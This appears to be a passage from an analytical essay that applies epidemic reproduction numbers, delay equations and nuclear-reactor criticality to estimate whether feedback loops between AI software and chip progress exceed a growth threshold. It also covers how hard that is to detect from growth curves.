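Epidemiologists have long had to work with too few observations. *Quantifying heterogeneous contact patterns in Japan* explains that a matrix for n age groups has n × n entries, but the data often provide only n values, such as one infection rate per group.

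Suppose two groups have 100 cases each, and the next generation has 80 cases in group 1 and 120 in group 2. All these matrices fit the data exactly:

| Who causes the infections | Group 1's row | Group 2's row | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group infects only itself | 0.8, 0 | 0, 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both groups infect others equally | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Group 1 causes every infection | 0.8, 0 | 1.2, 0 | 0.8 |

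The disease could be spreading, holding steady or dying out. An analyst who knows only how much software and chips improved has the same difficulty, because two observations are not enough to determine the matrix's four unknown entries.

Farrington, Kanaan and Gay (2001), in *Estimation of the basic reproduction number for infectious diseases*, identify this indeterminacy as the main difficulty in estimating R₀ from blood tests. The tests show how many people of each age have had a disease, but not who infected them.

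One response is to calculate the range of R₀ values that fit the data. Greenhalgh and Dietz did this for childhood infections such as measles and mumps in *Some Bounds on Estimates for Reproductive Ratios* (1994). They found that R₀ is highest when people mix only with their own group, as in the first row of the table, and identified the mixing pattern that gives the lowest value. They also found a separate lower limit for symmetric mixing, in which contacts are equally strong in both directions.

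If the two links in the example above must be equal, the eigenvalue can only be between 1.02 and 1.2, so the disease spreads. This symmetry is often a reasonable assumption for people, since a child's contact with an adult is also the adult's contact with the child. There is no similar reason to expect chips to help software as much as software helps chips.

Another response is to assume a layout for the "who acquires infection from whom" matrix, in which many entries share the same unknown value. *Contact patterns and their implied basic reproductive numbers*, a study of the virus that causes chickenpox, notes that n observations are enough if the layout is known and has n unknowns. But different assumed layouts can lead to quite different values of R₀.

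In the deer study, Potapov and colleagues estimated an R₀ of 4.00 with a standard error of 9.11 when they placed no restrictions on the four transmission entries. When they assumed that males and females infect only their own sex, and equally strongly, they got 3.95 with a standard error of 0.41. The data were the same in both cases, so nearly all of the extra precision came from the assumption. Still, across the twelve structures they tried, R₀ ranged from 2.0 to 4.6, and the four that fitted best gave 3.1 to 4.6. An analyst can't tell from these results which sex infects which, but can be fairly confident that the disease spreads.

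Sometimes a practical conclusion hardly depends on the matrix's structure. *The pre-vaccination regional epidemiological landscape of measles in Italy* uses proportionate mixing to get a lower limit on plausible values of R₀. That limit implies that 72% to 83% of people need vaccination, depending on the region. Allowing for a moderate preference for mixing within one's own age group raised these figures by only 1% to 3%.

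Contact surveys replace some of the assumptions with data. *Inferring age-specific differences in susceptibility to and infectiousness upon SARS-CoV-2 infection* assumes that infectious contacts are proportional to the social contacts people report, so the survey determines the relative sizes of the entries and only a single scale factor remains unknown. Similarly, *Who acquires infection from whom and how*, a review of diseases that infect several species, explains that researchers usually can't measure transmission between species directly, but can often compare how infectious the species are, for example by counting the parasite eggs that different animals shed each day.

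AI companies could similarly use their records to show which research projects use AI most and which outside results they adopt. If the relative sizes of the links were known, one good experiment could set their overall scale. If the best guess at that scale gave an eigenvalue of 0.8, the analyst would only have to find out whether the guess was at least 20% below the true value.

Even a good survey can underestimate a reproduction number if it averages over very different individuals. Farrington, Unkel and Anaya-Izquierdo (2013), in *Estimation of basic reproduction numbers*, warn that differences in individual contact rates raise R₀, and that most estimation methods ignore these differences. Suppose half of a group is three times as active as the other half, both in catching a disease and in passing it on. With proportionate mixing, the group's reproduction number is 25% higher than if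 everyone had the average activity. If AI research projects differed in the same way, a self term estimated at 0.85 from average activity would be 1.06.

### What restraining one loop would achieve

A government or company might be able to restrain only one of the loops. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they can vaccinate only one group, and they use the type reproduction number to work out how much control that group needs. Kuniya (2021), in *Structure of epidemic models*, gives the formula for two groups:

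T = K₁₁ + K₁₂·K₂₁/(1 − K₂₂)

T is the number of new cases in group 1 that result from one case in group 1, whether directly or through group 2. It excludes the descendants of those new cases.

If software is group 1, with self terms of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, and the product of the links between them is 0.18, a 1% improvement in software leads directly to a further 0.7% improvement in software. It also improves chips, where the self term doubles the effect, and this adds another 0.18/(1 − 0.5) = 0.36% to software. T is therefore 0.7 + 0.36 = 1.06. To bring the system back to the threshold, a policy would have to reduce everything software gains from the loops by 1 − 1/1.06, or about 6%. For chips, T is 0.5 + 0.18/(1 − 0.7) = 1.10, so a policy acting on chips alone would need a cut of about 9%.

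Restraining one group works only if the unrestrained group is below the threshold. If chips had a self term of 1.1, they would keep accelerating whatever anyone did about software. If the loop through revenue and training compute had a strength above 1, restraining algorithm research would not be enough.

For the two laboratories and the chip industry, the cuts are much larger when fewer groups take part:

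| Where the restraint applies | Required cut in gains from the loops |
|---|---|
| Laboratory A only | 26% |
| Chip industry only | 23% |
| Both laboratories | 11% |
| All three | 7% |

A larger percentage cut can affect less research overall if it applies to a smaller field. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* compares targeted epidemic controls by multiplying the required fraction of each group by the group's share of the population. In the two-group example, if software research costs three times as much as chip research, the 6% cut in software would affect about 4% of total research spending, while the 9% cut in chips would affect about 2%.

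The type reproduction number also requires fewer measurements than the full matrix. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* puts all the other carnivores into one group, because the number of dogs that need vaccination depends on the total number of infections that return to dogs, whichever species they come from. An analyst concerned with software could likewise treat chips, energy and revenue as one group and estimate the total improvement that returns to software through them, but would still have to check that this group is below the threshold without software.

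### Which entry to measure next

The value of a measurement depends on how much the eigenvalue responds to the entry and on how uncertain the entry is. For two groups, we can find the response by differentiating bc = (λ − a)(λ − d). If a, b, c and d change by small amounts da, db, dc and dd, the change in the eigenvalue is

dλ = [(λ − d)·da + (λ − a)·dd + c·db + b·dc] / (2λ − a − d)

The coefficient of each change is the eigenvalue's sensitivity to that entry. The sensitivity to one link is proportional to the strength of the link in the opposite direction, so changing a link affects the eigenvalue only if there is a link back.

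With self terms of 0.7 and 0.5 and links of 0.4 and 0.3, the eigenvalue is 0.96. The uncertainties in this table are invented:

| Entry | Value | Sensitivity | Uncertainty | Effect on the eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on itself | 0.7 | 0.64 | ±0.05 | ±0.03 |
| Chips on themselves | 0.5 | 0.36 | ±0.20 | ±0.07 |
| Chips on software | 0.4 | 0.42 | ±0.10 | ±0.04 |
| Software on chips | 0.3 | 0.55 | ±0.25 | ±0.14 |

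The eigenvalue is most sensitive to software's effect on itself, but the analyst should measure software's effect on chips next, because uncertainty about that effect could shift the eigenvalue by more than four times as much. The estimated eigenvalue is only 0.04 from the threshold, so even a rough measurement could show whether it is above the threshold.

For larger matrices, the sensitivity to entry (i, j) is the size of group j in the self-reproducing mix multiplied by how much an extra unit in group i eventually adds to the whole system. The second factor is scaled so that its products with the sizes of the groups add up to 1. A link therefore matters most if it leads from a fast-moving technology to one that strongly affects the rest.

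Sensitivities can be misleading when unmeasured entries are set to zero. If both links between software and chips start at zero, the sensitivity to each is also zero, because the effect of changing one link cannot return through the other. Testing the links one at a time would suggest that neither is worth measuring. But if both are actually 0.4, their product is 0.16 and the system is above the threshold. It is better to start from plausible values and vary the links in a circuit together.

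Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how well researchers and computing power can replace each other by giving teams random amounts of both, which would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. Their answers would be rough but could provide a first estimate of the link from computing power to software.

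## How fast the coupled loops would run, and what growth curves reveal

The dominant eigenvalue measures how much larger or smaller an improvement is after each trip round the loops, but not how long a trip takes. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, a 1% improvement grows to 2% after about seven trips. That takes less than four years if each trip lasts six months, and about 36 years if each lasts five years.

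### The delay equation

Burtsev follows a small extra improvement, ξ, which puts AI slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have taken:

dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vg·ξ(t − τ)

Here v is the speed of progress, σ is how quickly research gets harder as AI advances, g is the strength of the feedback, and τ is the time an improvement takes to speed up research. The first term shrinks the lead, because a larger lead means harder problems. The second term adds to it in proportion to the lead τ years ago, because a model still in training can't help with research yet.

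If the lead grows at a constant rate x, then ξ(t − τ) is ξ(t)·e^(−xτ), and the equation becomes

x + vσ = vg·e^(−xτ)

Setting x to zero leaves g = σ, so the threshold is at R = g/σ = 1 whatever the delay. (R is Burtsev's reproduction number for a single laboratory.) Above the threshold, the speed depends on τ and on the product vσ, the yearly rate at which research would become less productive without feedback. These are the solutions for an R of 1.15:

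| vσ, per year | Growth rate of the lead, half-year loop | Growth rate of the lead, five-year loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.027 |
| Without limit | 0.28 | 0.028 |

The last row gives the limit that Burtsev derives for very fast research, x = ln(R)/τ. At that speed, diminishing returns absorb each boost almost at once, so the lead is R times as large after every τ years. More researchers or chips can move a laboratory down the table toward this limit, but only a shorter loop or a higher R can take it beyond.

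The speed of progress grows at the same rate as the lead, because starting the same path a day earlier gives a small lead equal to one day's progress. The speed doubles in about two and a half years if the growth rate is 0.28 a year, and in about 25 years if it is 0.028.

### Loops with different delays

The AI loops have different delays. Forethought expects the software loop to have the shortest delay and the chip production loop the longest. In the limit of fast research, an analyst can account for these differences by multiplying each matrix entry by e^(−xτ), where τ is that entry's delay, and finding the x that makes the dominant eigenvalue 1.

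If every loop passes through AI labour, the eigenvalue is a sum and the calculation takes one line. For a software loop with a strength of 0.9 that returns in half a year, and a chip loop with a strength of 0.2 that returns in five years, it is

0.9·e^(−0.5x) + 0.2·e^(−5x) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.08 a year, so a lead doubles in roughly nine years. If the whole 1.1 ran through software, the rate would be ln(1.1)/0.5 = 0.19, and a lead would double in less than four years. The chip loop supplies less than a fifth of the total strength, but the system can't grow without it, so the chip loop's longer delay slows growth.

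The left side of the equation falls as x rises, so there is a positive solution exactly when the strengths add up to more than 1. Delays therefore can't move a system across the threshold, but they can make crossing it almost imperceptible. In the earlier example, the self terms are 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, the product of the links is 0.18, and the eigenvalue is 1.04. If every improvement to software takes half a year and every improvement to chips takes five years, a lead grows by 1.6% a year and takes more than 40 years to double.

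Nuclear reactors are controllable because of the same effect. When uranium-235 splits, more than 99% of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear at once. The other 0.65% or so are delayed, coming from the decay of the fragments seconds or even a minute later. In a reactor with a multiplication factor of 1.001 and a generation time of a ten-thousandth of a second, power would rise more than 20,000-fold in one second if all the neutrons were prompt. But the prompt neutrons alone have a multiplication factor of about 0.995, so the chain reaction can't grow without the delayed ones. Power therefore takes roughly a minute to rise by a factor of 2.7, which gives operators time to move the control rods. Above a multiplication factor of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and power rises too fast for operators to respond.

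The chip loop plays the part of the delayed neutrons as long as software is below the threshold alone. The table shows what happens if AI shortens the software cycle from half a year to two weeks, for two systems with the same total strength of 1.1:

| Strength of the loops | Rate with a half-year software cycle | Rate with a two-week software cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Software 0.9, chips 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
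| Software 1.05, chips 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.3 |

Even if software research were instant, the first system would grow at a rate of only ln(2)/5, or about 0.14 per year, because the software loop would amplify each chip improvement tenfold and then add nothing more until the next one five years later. The second system has no such limit. So even when the joint eigenvalue is known, the growth rate depends heavily on whether software is above 1 by itself. The contrast is milder than in a reactor, where delayed neutrons take about 100,000 times as long as prompt ones.

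### Why infinite growth needs shrinking generation times

In the continuous model of Davidson and colleagues, better AI speeds up research the moment it exists. Toby Ord objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) that real feedback comes in steps. Someone has to train the model, design the chip or run the experiment before the next round can start. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, after the same quantity in epidemics and chain reactions, and proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

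- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
- The improvements from all the rounds add up to infinity.

We can prove this by counting the rounds that finish before a date. If the generation times sum to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish before some date, and capability passes every level before then.

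Neither condition can compensate for the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability grows far more per round in the first loop, but only the second reaches infinite capability in finite time, because the sum of 1/n is infinite and the sum of 1/n^1.01 is finite.

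In a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, chips double in speed after two years. Because the AI researchers run on these chips, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. But suppose designing, making and installing a new chip takes at least a month. The first five doublings then go as before, and every later one takes a month. After four years the chips are 64 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed grows exponentially.

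Ord thinks such a floor is very likely. The loops in AI research take anywhere from decades, for a successor to today's chip-printing technology, to seconds, for rewriting the program that directs how a model works on a task. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Forethought is more hopeful about loops of intermediate length. Better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. This is a good reason to expect generation times to fall for a while, but a singularity would require them to fall all the way to zero.

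Shrinking doubling times don't show that capability will become infinite in finite time. If each round takes three months and successive rounds improve AI tenfold, a hundredfold, ten-thousandfold and so on, the doubling time approaches zero, but capability is still finite at every date.

### What survives of the threshold

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a fixed delay D to the usual equation for fully automated software research, so that the amount of AI labour depends on how good the software was D months ago. They prove that, with this delay, no value of r can produce infinite growth in finite time. But if r is above 1, the logarithm of capability eventually grows exponentially at a rate of ln(r)/D, which has the same form as Burtsev's limit.

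With an r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was 100 times as good as at the start would be 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good 6.4 months after that. So the threshold still separates a growth rate that keeps rising from one that doesn't, and Davidson and colleagues' condition on the loops keeps its meaning. (Li and colleagues prove this for one field. They list the criterion for coupled fields such as software and hardware, in a version with randomly timed ideas, as an open problem.)

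The predicted singularity dates don't hold once the models include delays. In Li and colleagues' calibration, software at first improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and without a delay it reaches infinity after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay and no improvement before the start, their equation makes software only about ten times as good by that date, compared with 13 times under steady doubling every 4.5 months. Davidson and colleagues report a singularity within six years for full software automation and 5% automation elsewhere. Their model also has no delays, and growth would still be finite at that date if each loop took even a few weeks.

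Once generation times reach their minimum, growth depends on how much each round improves AI. If each round improves it by a fixed percentage, as Ord finds plausible, growth becomes exponential. An r above 1 implies that later rounds bring larger percentage gains, because more AI researchers take part in them. Whether the gains do increase depends on the bottlenecks described in the earlier section on changing strengths, especially the limits to parallel research.

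Knowing that the system is above the threshold also gives little information about timing when r is uncertain. Li and colleagues take a range for r of 0.73 to 2.09, one of the published 90% intervals, which implies a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time to the singularity in the model without delays is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The mean is infinite because r could be only barely above 1.

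Even if r is known to be 1.386, the random timing of ideas adds further uncertainty about when a singularity would occur, though it does not change the threshold. If each idea improves software by 1%, 90% of simulated singularities fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles the quality of software, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

### What a growth curve shows

Burtsev writes that rapid progress is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of being above the threshold. It isn't sufficient because outside effort raises the speed of progress without changing R. The hypothetical field from earlier, with a loop strength of 0.6, settles at 60% growth a year if outside inputs raise research effort by 20% a year. If they raised it by 40% a year, the field would settle at 120% growth but remain just as far below the threshold.

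The reverse case is harder to spot. One example is Burtsev's scenario in which the loop only just passes the threshold. Working out the speed of progress from the paper's equations gives:

| Capability | Reproduction number | Progress per year | Progress per year without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.039 | 0.020 |

The system spends about five years above the threshold, during which its speed hardly changes. An observer who had only the third column would see steady progress throughout. The feedback is strong, but its whole effect is to cancel the slowdown shown in the last column. At the peak, a lead grows by only about 0.5% a year.

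Even a rising growth rate doesn't show whether a curve will reach infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In economic models with fixed exponents, this would be the start of hyperbolic growth. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

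Whether growth becomes infinite depends on how the speed of progress responds to capability at every level above the present one, and two possible responses that fit everything observed so far can differ at higher levels. Ord concludes that returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an approaching singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for a singularity, but it is limited. Ord would also consider how the elasticity has been changing, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

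World population is a famous example of a failed extrapolation. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, writing a month before that date, note that it is still finite.

The choice of measure can also create a singularity. For example, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, and that level of reliability may be an ordinary achievement on a narrow set of tasks. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind.

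Ord's argument concerns infinite growth. The more modest question of whether growth is accelerating at all does have an answer in finite data, but it can come late. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every new idea the moment it arrives, knows how often ideas arrived at the start, and knows exactly how much each idea would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. The observer has to decide between acceleration and steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way:

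| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time needed | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress comes in a few large jumps, the acceleration is almost over by the time the observer can be confident of it. Real observers know much less than this one. Not knowing the starting rate would probably raise the number of ideas needed to be confident by about 60%, although Li and colleagues haven't proved this figure.

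### Reading the distance to the threshold from below

Reactor operators can find the threshold without crossing it. They place a neutron source in a subcritical reactor, which multiplies the source's output by 1/(1 − k), a factor of ten at k = 0.9 and a hundred at k = 0.99. This factor is hard to extrapolate because it rises steeply near the threshold, but its inverse, 1 − k, falls to zero there. Operators therefore add fuel in steps, plot the inverse of the neutron count after each step, and extend the line to estimate how much fuel would make the reactor critical.

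Growth below the threshold can be read in a similar way, with human labour and other outside inputs as the source. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks everywhere doubles long-run growth and that growth explodes at 13%. If growth without AI is set to 1, its inverse falls from 1 at no automation to 0.5 at 8%. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 16%, so the method gives a usable warning but puts the threshold three percentage points too high.

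One reason is that automation also shrinks the source. As AI takes over tasks, growth in human labour contributes less, and the line bends downwards. The simplified growth formula from earlier, (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f), shows how the estimate would improve with more steps. (It gives slightly faster growth at 8% than the authors' own figure.)

| Automation | Long-run growth, relative to none | Inverse | Threshold predicted from the last two points |
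|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | |
| 4% | 1.4 | 0.73 | 14.7% |
| 8% | 2.3 | 0.43 | 13.8% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| 12% | 9.1 | 0.11 | 13.3% |

The predictions converge on the true value of 13.3%, but all except the last are too high, so anyone relying on them would slightly overestimate how much room was left. Dividing the human share, 1 − f, rather than 1, by the growth factor would correct for the shrinking source and give a straight line.

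### When growth is out of balance

All these figures are for long-run growth, after the economy has fully adjusted to each level of automation. A subcritical reactor settles quickly, so its operators can wait for it to do so after every step. AI technologies could take decades to settle, and by then the level of automation would have changed again.

The hypothetical field with a β of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6 shows how large the error can be. Outside inputs raise its research effort by 20% a year, and without feedback the field grows by 24% a year. In this table, a feedback loop starts at year 0. The last column is the loop strength an analyst would infer at year 5 by treating growth as balanced. This inferred strength is 1 minus the ratio of 24% to the observed growth rate.

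| True loop strength | Growth at year 5 | Growth at year 10 | Growth in the long run | Strength inferred at year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% | 41% | 60% | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 65% | 240% | 0.41 |
| 1.1 | 48% | 104% | Infinite at year 20 | 0.50 |

After five years, the supercritical loop appears to be only halfway to the threshold. Waiting longer is of limited help, because the inferred strength reaches 1 only when growth becomes infinite and can never exceed it.

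A better test is how fast the growth rate itself is rising. Growth in outside inputs raises the field's growth rate by λ × 20% = 12% a year. The loop is above the threshold if the growth rate is rising faster than that, and below it if the rise is slower. At year 5, the growth rates of the three fields are rising by about 5%, 10% and 14% a year, so all three are accelerating but only the third is above the threshold.

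This test requires a good estimate of how fast outside inputs are growing. An analyst who estimated their growth at 15% a year when it was really 20% would expect a push of only 9% a year, calculate the second loop's strength as 1.05 instead of 0.9, and wrongly conclude that it is above the threshold. AI companies have been raising their spending on staff and computing power several times faster than 20% a year, so in practice the error could be larger.

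With several loops, the data must also run long enough to include the effect of the slowest loop that matters. In the example with a software loop of 0.9 and a chip loop of 0.2, improvements made today take five years to produce further improvements through chips. Until then, their measured effect includes only the software loop's 0.9, so the system appears to be below the threshold. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and subsequent reinforcement learning. An analyst would need the same figures from chip designers and factories to know how many years of data are enough.
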